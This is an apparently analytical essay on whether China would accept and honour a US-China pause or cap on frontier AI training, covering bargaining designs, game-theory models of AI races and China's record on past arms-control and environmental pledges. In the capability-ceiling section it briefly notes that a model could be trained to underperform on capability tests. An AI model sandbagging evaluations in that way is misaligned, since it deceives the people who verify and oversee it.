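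A freeze is the easiest of the four for Washington to defend at home and the hardest for Beijing. China would have to give up its hope of catching up, and its companies would still be short of chips. It might agree anyway if it feared an imminent American breakthrough, which would make *L* very low.

China's incentive to accept an equal compute cap depends almost entirely on where negotiators set it. A cap at the size of the largest American training run would leave China room to grow. A much lower cap, like the one in the MIRI draft, would work like a freeze, because American companies would keep large models that Chinese companies could no longer match. Even under a generous cap, American companies could use their extra chips to run more experiments and serve more customers.

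China would probably slightly prefer a capability ceiling to a compute cap, because its companies could make up for having fewer chips with better methods. The leader would reach the ceiling first and stop, while the follower would continue until it caught up. Altman and Brockman's November proposal is close to this design. But a compute cap is easier to verify, because inspectors can't yet measure capability as reliably as they can count chips. A company could also train a model to do badly on capability tests.

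### Chips as a bargaining counter

China would most likely prefer to accept limits in exchange for chips, because it would gain something immediately and its officials have asked for relief from the export controls since the 2024 talks. The offer might even persuade a government that still thought it had a fair chance of winning. But Nvidia chips may be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume, because Beijing itself restricts their purchase. A government that wants independence would value chipmaking equipment or memory technology more than finished chips. The MIRI draft makes chips easier to buy than equipment, which is the opposite of what China would want.

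The exchange also poses a serious problem for Washington, because China would keep any chips it had already received if the agreement collapsed. In the worked example, a delivery that raised China's chance of catching up from 15 to 40 percent would raise what it demands for accepting limits from 21.2 to 39.6, so terms that satisfied Beijing when it signed might not satisfy it a year later. Rented computing power would be safer to trade. Washington could license Chinese companies to use foreign data centers that inspectors could visit, and cut off access if China broke the agreement. The licensing rule of November 2026 gives the administration a legal tool for doing this. Beijing would dislike depending on computing power that Washington could cut off.

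American opposition to any such trade is strong. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Communist Party close the gap. In a set of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic urges democracies not to make it easier for the party to catch up. McGuire wants export controls to stay out of the dialogue entirely.

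Washington has already let China buy better chips in exchange for revenue, a concession that a negotiator could have offered in return for a limit on AI training. Chatham House notes that Trump relaxed the controls on the H200 and put a 25 percent tariff on it. The sale shows that a president can let China buy better chips and survive politically. But it also makes the next offer of chips a weaker incentive, because Beijing has seen that it may get them without promising anything.

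Erratic US policy further weakens the offer of chip access. Trump scrapped the Biden administration's global rule on chip exports in May 2025 and then loosened some controls, while Congress worked on bills to tighten them. China would discount any promise of access that a later president or Congress could withdraw, especially if its own concession, such as letting inspectors see where its chips are, were hard to reverse.

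Of the four designs, a capability ceiling is probably the most plausible for Washington to offer and Beijing to accept. American executives have already proposed something like it, and it would not require the United States to lift the chip controls. But the United States would have to let China catch up, at least in the capabilities the ceiling covered. Bessent and Trump both say they want the United States to stay ahead, so under current policy Washington would not offer any of the four.

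### What formal models of AI races find

Economists and philosophers have built more careful models than the one above, and several treat the two sides as equals. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models two identical countries that choose once and simultaneously whether to speed up. It assumes that exactly one will develop AGI and that both have the same information. The countries are more likely to race when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, and cooperation is more stable when the risks are larger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, similarly finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

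*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it doubts the other, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The distinction matters for China because inspections alone could solve a trust dilemma, while a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties or rewards. But the argument assumes that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments put survival first. A Chinese leader who sees AI mainly as an industrial technology may not accept the first assumption.

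*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures rivalry. A country that pauses alone loses security because its rival's capability keeps growing. The same formula can also support the leverage argument. If ψ is 0.8, a follower whose capability grows less than 80 percent as fast as the leader's loses security every year that both race, so it would gain from a joint freeze. The chip shortage could slow China's progress to below that rate.

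Three other models include a leader and a follower, and their results differ. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute. Racing gives a state a speed advantage over a rival that has paused, but a racer that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. In the model, the leader becomes more willing to pause as its lead grows, while the laggard becomes less willing.

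Under their formula, when the winner takes everything and both states are fairly sure who would win, a laggard that is level with the leader will race against a paused rival unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. That figure rises to about 4.2 as the gap becomes very large, because a racing laggard causes a catastrophe only if it wins. A weak laggard probably won't win, so it takes on little extra risk for its small chance of victory.

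This result is weaker evidence against leverage than it looks, because Roussel and colleagues ask whether the laggard would race after the leader had already stopped, which is a question about cheating or free riding. They also assume that a mutual pause leaves each side's odds of winning unchanged. On that assumption, both states always prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, because the pause removes the danger without reducing either side's chances. Their model therefore suggests that a chip-poor China would be willing to join a pause but tempted to break it.

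*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models the follower's temptation to cheat. The follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, those ideas run out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. With the leader's compute, it would need only 4.4 months, and the two governments would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter it from cheating.

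In Gan's main example, both countries gain enough from a pause to justify the cost of this monitoring until nearly month 19. After that, the follower's growing stock of chips would let it catch up too quickly, even though neither country's models had improved. With equal compute and the same monitoring costs, the agreement could not start. The chip shortage would therefore make a pause with China considerably easier to police.

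But Gan also finds that a weaker follower can have less interest in the agreement. In the main example, each country would win half of the control over the future in an open race. If the leader would win 55 percent instead, the pause is sustainable only until about month 11, and at 60 percent it lasts less than 3 months. In his model, a pause preserves each side's share of control, so a weaker follower has less to protect from disaster and more to gain by cheating. The odds-preserving pause above shows the same pattern. The effect would be much weaker if the agreement gave the follower a better share. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the months are not forecasts.

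His simulations also suggest that chip controls gain fairly little time. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a rough stand-in for restricting its hardware, adds a month and a half to its catch-up time. Halving the spread of ideas from the leader adds almost three months. The two restrictions differ in size, and he doesn't estimate what either would cost, but the results suggest that a government worried about cheating should protect its companies' research secrets as well as their chips.

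Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, come closest to showing how a capability ceiling might work. In their model, two companies continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while the safe level of capability rises steadily as safety research advances. The risk of disaster depends only on how far the more advanced company has gone beyond that level. Each company profits from its own capability and loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

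When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but a pattern called pacing is. In pacing, the follower always races, while the leader stops at some distance above the safe level and waits until either the safe level or the follower catches up. Once the follower catches up, both companies pause, unless they are already so far above the safe level that they prefer to keep racing. At intermediate risk, either pattern can be stable.

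In this model a follower never has to accept second place, which fits the lock-in argument well. The leader also doesn't need to trust the follower to stop, because the follower isn't supposed to stop yet. A chip shortage would presumably lengthen the leader's wait. The main weakness is the assumption that the follower's AI systems add no danger of their own while it catches up. That is doubtful for China, whose companies let anyone download many of their best systems. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, so the leader would need to see what the follower was building.

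There is also a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own chance of a setback. Players tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and to copy an opponent who had just chosen it.

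If governments behaved the same way, maximum pressure might make China more reckless instead of more willing to negotiate. But this is weak evidence. The experiment did not support its preregistered hypotheses, and a player's position had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two full analyses. The players also could not sign an agreement, and the risks they took affected only themselves, not both sides. Still, the result is a useful warning that a losing side may take more risks.

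### What would show which argument is right

China's behavior so far fits a strategy of waiting out the chip shortage at least as well as it fits the view that the shortage gives Washington leverage. Beijing has limited purchases of American chips that would relieve the shortage now. Under tighter export controls, it has kept talking about AI safety but has not become visibly more willing to limit training. This lack of visible change is only weak evidence against leverage, because Washington has not asked China to limit training.

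The November restrictions on rented compute will provide a better test of McGuire's argument once the grace period for existing data centers ends in February 2027. The argument would look much stronger if strict enforcement widened the capability gap and Chinese officials then began to ask about limits on American training. If they instead subsidized Huawei more heavily, released riskier models or suspended the AI dialogue, it would look weaker. A Chinese request for limits after a serious AI accident would be harder to interpret, since fear of disaster alone could explain it.

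American negotiators could test the lock-in argument by describing both a freeze and a ceiling to He Lifeng and comparing his reactions. If the Chinese government objected mainly to permanent second place, it would reject the freeze and then ask how high the ceiling was. If it dismissed both without asking, lock-in would not explain the refusal.

If Beijing were waiting until it could make enough of its own chips, it would care most about when limits began and how they affected chipmaking. It might propose limits that began around 2030, insist that any agreement exempt chipmaking research, or ask for chipmaking equipment when Washington offered H200s. This strategy would look less likely if Beijing approved large purchases of American chips, because a country that expected to have enough of its own soon would have less reason to depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

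## Whether China would keep an agreement it signed

An agreement would fail if Chinese laboratories secretly kept training, even if its terms suited Beijing when it signed. McGuire expects this to happen, citing China's distrust of arms control and its poor record of keeping commitments. He thinks the distrust exists partly because China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into taking limits seriously. His article doesn't name a commitment that China broke, so his claim needs checking against actual cases.

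China has promised to stop testing nuclear weapons, exporting missile technology, stealing trade secrets for its companies and making a gas that destroys the ozone layer. Foreign governments or scientists have accused it of breaking each promise. The more recent 2024 statement on nuclear decisions and 2026 understanding on military AI provide no useful evidence, because outsiders can't tell whether either government is keeping them.

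### Nuclear tests since 1996

China conducted 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, then stopped and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Like the United States, it has never ratified the treaty, which is not in force. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for tests anyway. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the network, says it can detect explosions equal to about 500 tons of TNT or more, a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. No Chinese test of that size is known to have occurred since 1996.

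The American accusations concern tests that the network could miss. In 2019 the State Department said China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but did not call this a violation. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes the first direct charge, which Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno made on February 6, 2026. DiNanno said China had tested a nuclear explosive on June 22, 2020, and had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

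The public evidence doesn't settle whether the alleged test took place. The network recorded two tiny events that day, 12 seconds apart, and Floyd said they were too weak to identify the cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of tunnels at the Chinese test site from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, but the site is large and an underground test might leave no visible trace.

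A successful decoupled test would be hard to distinguish from no test. In hard rock, decoupling can make an explosion seem 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-ton test would register as about 8 to 15 tons. What counts as a breach is also unclear, because governments never agreed on exactly when an experiment becomes a nuclear test, according to Rodgers and Bermudez. They say China could have crossed the line by accident during a safety experiment, as American scientists did in the 1950s.

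Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian called the charge "completely groundless" and said Washington was fabricating a pretext to resume its own tests. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. By August 2026 the State Department's Christopher Yeaw was using the suspected Chinese tests to justify preparations for testing, according to *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem 2026). Lin was right about how Washington would use the accusation. But American officials had raised similar suspicions in 2019, so they probably didn't invent the accusation as a pretext.

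Another American complaint may matter more for an AI agreement. In 2020 the State Department reported that China had been blocking the test ban organization's access to its seismic sensors, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the department's report for offering little evidence. If the complaint is true, China might also block inspectors' data under an AI agreement that left it able to do so.

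China appears to have kept the part of its promise that foreigners can check from a distance. At most a few governments know what it has done on a scale too small to detect that way. A pause on AI training could have the same weakness if foreign governments could see the largest data centers but not the smaller ones.

### Missile and nuclear exports

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a group of countries that restrict exports of missiles and their parts. China isn't a member but has promised to observe similar limits. *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Kan 1996), a report for the US Congress, records that the US government found in 1991 and again in 1993 that China had violated the regime's guidelines by sending Pakistan parts for the short-range M-11 missile.

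In November 2000, China formally pledged not to export ballistic missile technology restricted by the Missile Technology Control Regime. In return, the United States waived sanctions on China for earlier transfers to Pakistan and Iran and resumed work on licenses for American companies to launch satellites on Chinese rockets, Scoblic (2000) reported in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*. Less than ten months later, the United States imposed new sanctions that blocked satellite exports again. China had "apparently violated" the pledge by transferring technology to Pakistan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*.

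This is the best example in support of McGuire's view. China accepted a reward for a promise and apparently broke the promise within a year. American intelligence detected the transfers fairly quickly, but getting caught in the 1990s had not stopped China from making such transfers again. Washington imposed further sanctions in July 2002.

The Chinese state's own conduct later improved. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Nuclear and Missile Proliferation* (2021) reports that by 2021 the government had apparently ended its direct involvement in nuclear and missile transfers, but Chinese companies and individuals were still exporting relevant goods, particularly to Iran and North Korea. Defence Industry Europe's *CRS report warns Chinese entities continue to support Iran, North Korea* summarizes a newer report to Congress with similar findings. Chinese officials have answered such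 criticism with general support for nonproliferation. In December 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's arms control chief, said China was ready to cooperate on it "with all countries."

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Beijing is unable to stop these exporters or doesn't try very hard. Beijing could use the same uncertainty as an excuse if a Chinese AI company broke a pause. Negotiators could reduce the problem by making each government responsible for what its companies do, whether or not it knew about it.

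### Commercial hacking

On September 25, 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give its companies an advantage. The agreement left both governments free to spy for military or political reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, the two leaders also set up a dialogue, due to meet twice a year, to review how each side handled the other's requests for help with malicious hacking.

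At first the agreement seemed to work. In June 2016, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* reported that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by 90 percent in two years, and that American security executives and government advisers thought Beijing was keeping its word. The figure came from the security company FireEye, which was more cautious about what had caused the drop.

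FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups that the company suspected of operating in China or serving Chinese interests. The decline in break-ins had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributed it to Xi's reorganization of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking and growing American pressure. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014, and in 2015 it was preparing sanctions. After the agreement, 13 of the groups still broke into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

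In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese men with hacking for a group called APT10, in association with China's Ministry of State Security. They allegedly broke into firms that manage other companies' computer systems and gained access to clients in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that this violated the 2015 commitment. Pompeo and Nielsen (2018) said in *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers* only that the United States was "concerned" that it did. They dated the hacking to at least 2014, so it would have continued through the months when the agreement seemed to be working. A single break-in at a managing firm can expose dozens of clients, so part of the decline that FireEye measured may have come from hackers needing fewer break-ins.

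*US fabricated cyber espionage charges, Beijing says* (Zhou, 2018) reports that China's foreign ministry denied the charges, accused Washington of "fabricating facts out of thin air" and said the government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets. The American evidence had not been through a trial, and Rosenstein could only hope that the two men would someday face one.

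American pressure probably reduced Chinese hacking for a while, but the agreement itself probably added little. Its wording also made breaches hard to prove, because they depended on the thief's purpose. FireEye saw hackers target navigation technology, which could help either a navy or a company. A pause that banned training frontier models but let laboratories use chips for research or serving customers would have a similar flaw, unless inspectors could tell these uses apart.

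### The banned gas from eastern China

Manufacturers once used the gas CFC-11 widely in refrigerators and insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to end production by 2010. China announced that it had stopped in July 2007, according to Feng, in *Ozone-depleting substances test China’s commitment to global treaty*. Governments report their own production to the UN, and their reports indicated that the phase-out had succeeded. But by 2013 scientists could see that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected.

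Measuring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan detected plumes of polluted air from the mainland. Researchers used wind records to trace much of the extra gas to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. These estimates appear in *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature’s 18 February 2021* (2021), from NOAA, the US government's atmospheric agency.

| Period | World emissions of CFC-11, tonnes a year | Eastern China, tonnes a year |
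|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure to 2018) | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

Feng reports that some foam makers used the banned gas because legal substitutes cost more. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, publicly blamed the Chinese foam industry in July 2018 and estimated that it had been using more than 10,000 tonnes of the gas a year.

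Chinese officials promptly checked 19 foam companies, found CFC-11 at one and kept investigating six others, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. A wider crackdown that August covered 1,172 businesses. The authorities destroyed two illegal production sites and seized 29.9 tons of the gas, Cooling Post reported. That is about 0.3 percent of the campaigners' estimate for a single year, although the producers would already have sold most of what they made.

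Chinese officials still denied that the problem was large. In May 2019 an environment ministry center called significant use of the gas "impossible" (Hou, 2019, *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*). A few days later a ministry spokesperson said that national inspections and data did not support the study that had traced the gas to China (Zhao and Zhou, 2019, *China Denies Role in Increased Emissions of Banned Ozone-Depleting Gas*). Yet at the time, emissions from eastern China were falling to their old level.

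*A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) suggests that timely reporting, followed by action from Chinese industry and government, may have prevented a serious delay in the ozone layer's recovery. The paper also found that emissions of two related chemicals had dropped a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production fell during 2017 and 2018. Some producers may therefore have stopped before the scandal became public in May 2018.

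This case is encouraging for a pause because foreign scientists caught the breach without entering China, and the emissions then fell even though Beijing never accepted the accusation. It is also worrying because China's own reports had included none of the illegal production, and because about five years passed between the first rise in emissions and the public discovery, long enough for a company to train several generations of AI models.

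### How well China enforced its ban on bitcoin mining

There is no sign that the national government wanted anyone to make CFC-11. The case shows that a pause could fail even if China's leaders meant to keep it, because they would have to make Chinese companies comply. The nearest precedent is the ban on cryptocurrency mining in June 2021. Bitcoin miners compete to earn new coins by solving numerical puzzles on specialized computers. Like AI developers, they need a lot of chips and electricity.

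Researchers at Cambridge University estimate each country's share of the world's bitcoin mining power using data from several mining pools, which are groups of miners who work together. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) covers the period before the ban, and *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) covers the summer after it. The later figures come from *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022).

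| Date | China's reported share of world bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021, two months before the ban | 46% |
| July and August 2021, just after it | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

Worldwide Bitcoin mining power dropped by 38 percent in June 2021, roughly China's share just before the ban, so most Chinese miners must have switched off their machines. The reported fall to zero in China's share is less believable, because the early data covered only about 37 percent of the network and miners can hide their location by routing their connection through another country. The Cambridge researchers doubt that China could have rebuilt a fifth of world mining in a month. They think many miners carried on secretly and later stopped hiding their location.

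Secret mining also seems to have grown. China's share of the world's mining power fell slightly between September and January, but the world total was rising quickly. The Cambridge figures imply that mining power in China rose from 30 to about 40 quintillion guesses per second, an increase of about 30 percent in four months. The miners used small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid to avoid detection.

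Frontier AI training would be much harder to hide in this way.

| | Bitcoin mining | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Size of site | Any size, because the machines work almost independently | Usually thousands of chips close together, because they constantly exchange data |
| Power use | Divisible among many small supplies | About 14 megawatts for 10,000 H100s and 140 megawatts for 100,000 |
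| Number of operators | Many, often anonymous | Perhaps a dozen companies, all known to the government |

Beijing could probably shut down every known frontier training run in China within days. Its ability to stop secret runs would depend on how much training compute the agreement allowed. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need only about 1.4 megawatts and, on Scher and colleagues' assumptions, could reach the limit in the MIRI draft in about 12 days. If the limit were a hundred times higher, the same site would need more than three years. A very low limit might therefore mean Beijing had to track down small operators, as it did with the miners, while a high one would mainly require it to watch a few large companies.

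The mining ban also pushed mining abroad. Between April and August 2021, Kazakhstan's share of world mining rose from 8.2 to 18.1 percent and the American share from 16.8 to 35.4 percent. Chinese AI companies could move training abroad without shipping any machines, since they already rent about as much computing power there as Chinese factories have supplied. A pause would have to cover what these companies do in other countries as well as what happens in China.

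The mining ban was also politically easier than a pause would be. Bitcoin mattered little to the government's plans, whereas officials at every level have orders to promote AI. Although the ban is good evidence that Beijing can stop a computing industry, it does little to show that Beijing would keep restricting one it values.

### Enforcement in a one-party state

Some treaty designs rely on institutions that China doesn't have. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a 20-year moratorium during which independent national regulators would license AI developers and shut down those that broke the rules. Critics object that no Chinese regulator is independent of the party. If senior leaders or powerful local officials wanted a laboratory to continue, the regulator would find it very hard to refuse.

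China's regulators can act forcefully when the leadership supports them. In November 2020 they stopped the payments company Ant Group from going public just before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulation. The leadership could stop a training run just as abruptly. But Chinese enforcement often comes in short campaigns, and a foreign government would want to know that the rules would still apply after the leadership's attention moved elsewhere.

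Local officials are more likely than national regulators to undermine an agreement. Their careers depend partly on growth and investment, so they have reason to protect a successful local company. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. They changed their behavior only after Beijing sent its own inspectors. Foam makers in the same two provinces were using CFC-11 during those years. A city that had invested heavily in an AI company could similarly help it understate the size of a training run or delay an inspection.

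This objection is stronger against designs that trust each country to police itself than against the MIRI draft, which would put American inspectors at Chinese sites. China already accepts foreign inspectors in its civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency works alongside Chinese bodies that answer to the party. So outside checks can work even if the Chinese agency involved isn't independent, but that agency needs clear orders from China's leaders and enough authority to overrule a provincial government.

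Central control would not stop the leadership itself from cheating. Leaders could tell a laboratory to keep training in secret, and no Chinese court, newspaper or opposition party would be likely to expose it. The temptation would probably grow as China made more of its own chips, because it would then have less to lose if other countries cut off chip supplies.

### Why Beijing would doubt Washington

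Chinese officials likewise accuse the United States of breaking rules it expects others to keep, as Lin did when replying on nuclear testing. After the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American spying in 2013, a Global Times editorial quoted by FireEye said the leaks had demonstrated American "hypocrisy and arrogance." FireEye thought the revelations had weakened Washington's ability to criticize Chinese hacking. The United States answered that spying for national security differs from stealing for companies, but Beijing had little reason to find that distinction important.

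The United States has also left several agreements it had signed or negotiated. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. In 2020, as the Federation of American Scientists noted, the Trump administration announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights.

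The Iran nuclear deal is the most relevant precedent for trading AI limits for chips. Iran accepted limits and inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew and restored the sanctions even though international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. China had also signed the deal, so its leaders know that a new US president can abandon an agreement that the other side is keeping.

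China also has a practical reason to worry about secret American training. If the United States has about 72 percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, 1 percent of its stock would be more than 140,000 chips, enough to cross the MIRI limit in about two hours by Scher and colleagues' figures. The same percentage of China's stock would be about 28,000. American companies could therefore hide a much larger violation among their ordinary work than Chinese companies could, and Beijing's inspectors would need at least as much access as Washington's.

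Other features of American life make cheating harder. Employees of AI companies talk to journalists, and many signed the 2026 letter in favor of pacing. Courts and congressional committees can demand documents. This might not reassure Beijing much, because a free press can't prevent an open withdrawal, which would hurt China as much as secret cheating. Presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, and they can drop an informal understanding even more easily.

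Neither country can rely on the other to judge compliance fairly. The best-known regular account of China's conduct is the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which also covers American compliance. Chinese officials have no more reason to trust its judgments than Americans have to trust the Chinese ministry that called large-scale use of CFC-11 impossible. An AI agreement would need measurements that both sides accepted before any dispute began.

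### The conditions under which China has complied

The past cases differ in how easily outsiders could detect a breach, how much China gave up by complying and whether its rivals accepted the same limit.

| Promise | Detection by outsiders | Cost to China of complying | Same limit for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear tests | Immediate for large tests, unreliable for tiny ones | Low in 1996, just after a series of tests, but higher if it now wants new warheads | Yes |
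| No missile technology exports | Fairly quick, through American intelligence | Lost sales and influence, especially in Pakistan | Yes for members of the regime, though China had no part in writing its rules |
| No commercial hacking | Often months or years late | Loss of a cheap source of foreign technology | Yes, but Washington said it did not do this anyway |
| No CFC-11 | About five years late | Low for the country, higher for foam makers | Yes |

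China has complied best when outsiders could detect a breach without its help and when complying required little sacrifice. It has complied worst when a breach was profitable and the Chinese state could deny responsibility. Detection alone didn't prevent repeated missile transfers to Pakistan, and an equal limit didn't stop Chinese companies from breaking the CFC-11 rules, which bound every country. But the moratorium on large nuclear tests, which combined reliable detection with an equal limit and initially required little sacrifice, has lasted for 30 years.

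McGuire calls China's record poor, which is fair for missile exports and probably for commercial hacking. It doesn't fit the moratorium on large nuclear tests, and it is too simple for CFC-11. The record better supports his other claim, that China is more likely to comply when it fears detection and reprisal. Chinese hacking declined after the American indictments, and the state's role in missile transfers apparently ended after years of sanctions, but this doesn't prove that the indictments or sanctions were the cause.

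A frontier training pause would be harder for China to keep than any of these promises, because it would restrict a technology that the leadership considers strategic while a rival was ahead. An equal ceiling would disadvantage China less than a freeze. Under either one, inspectors would need to detect a forbidden run within weeks, before the model was finished, which is much faster than the CFC-11 and APT10 violations were detected. That depends on verification technology that both governments trust.

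The missile pledge suggests how a penalty could work, since Washington took back the satellite launch business when China apparently broke its promise. Washington could withdraw access to rented computing power in the same way. To accept such a penalty, Beijing would need a comparable way to punish an American breach, such as the right to resume training immediately or to restrict rare earth supplies.
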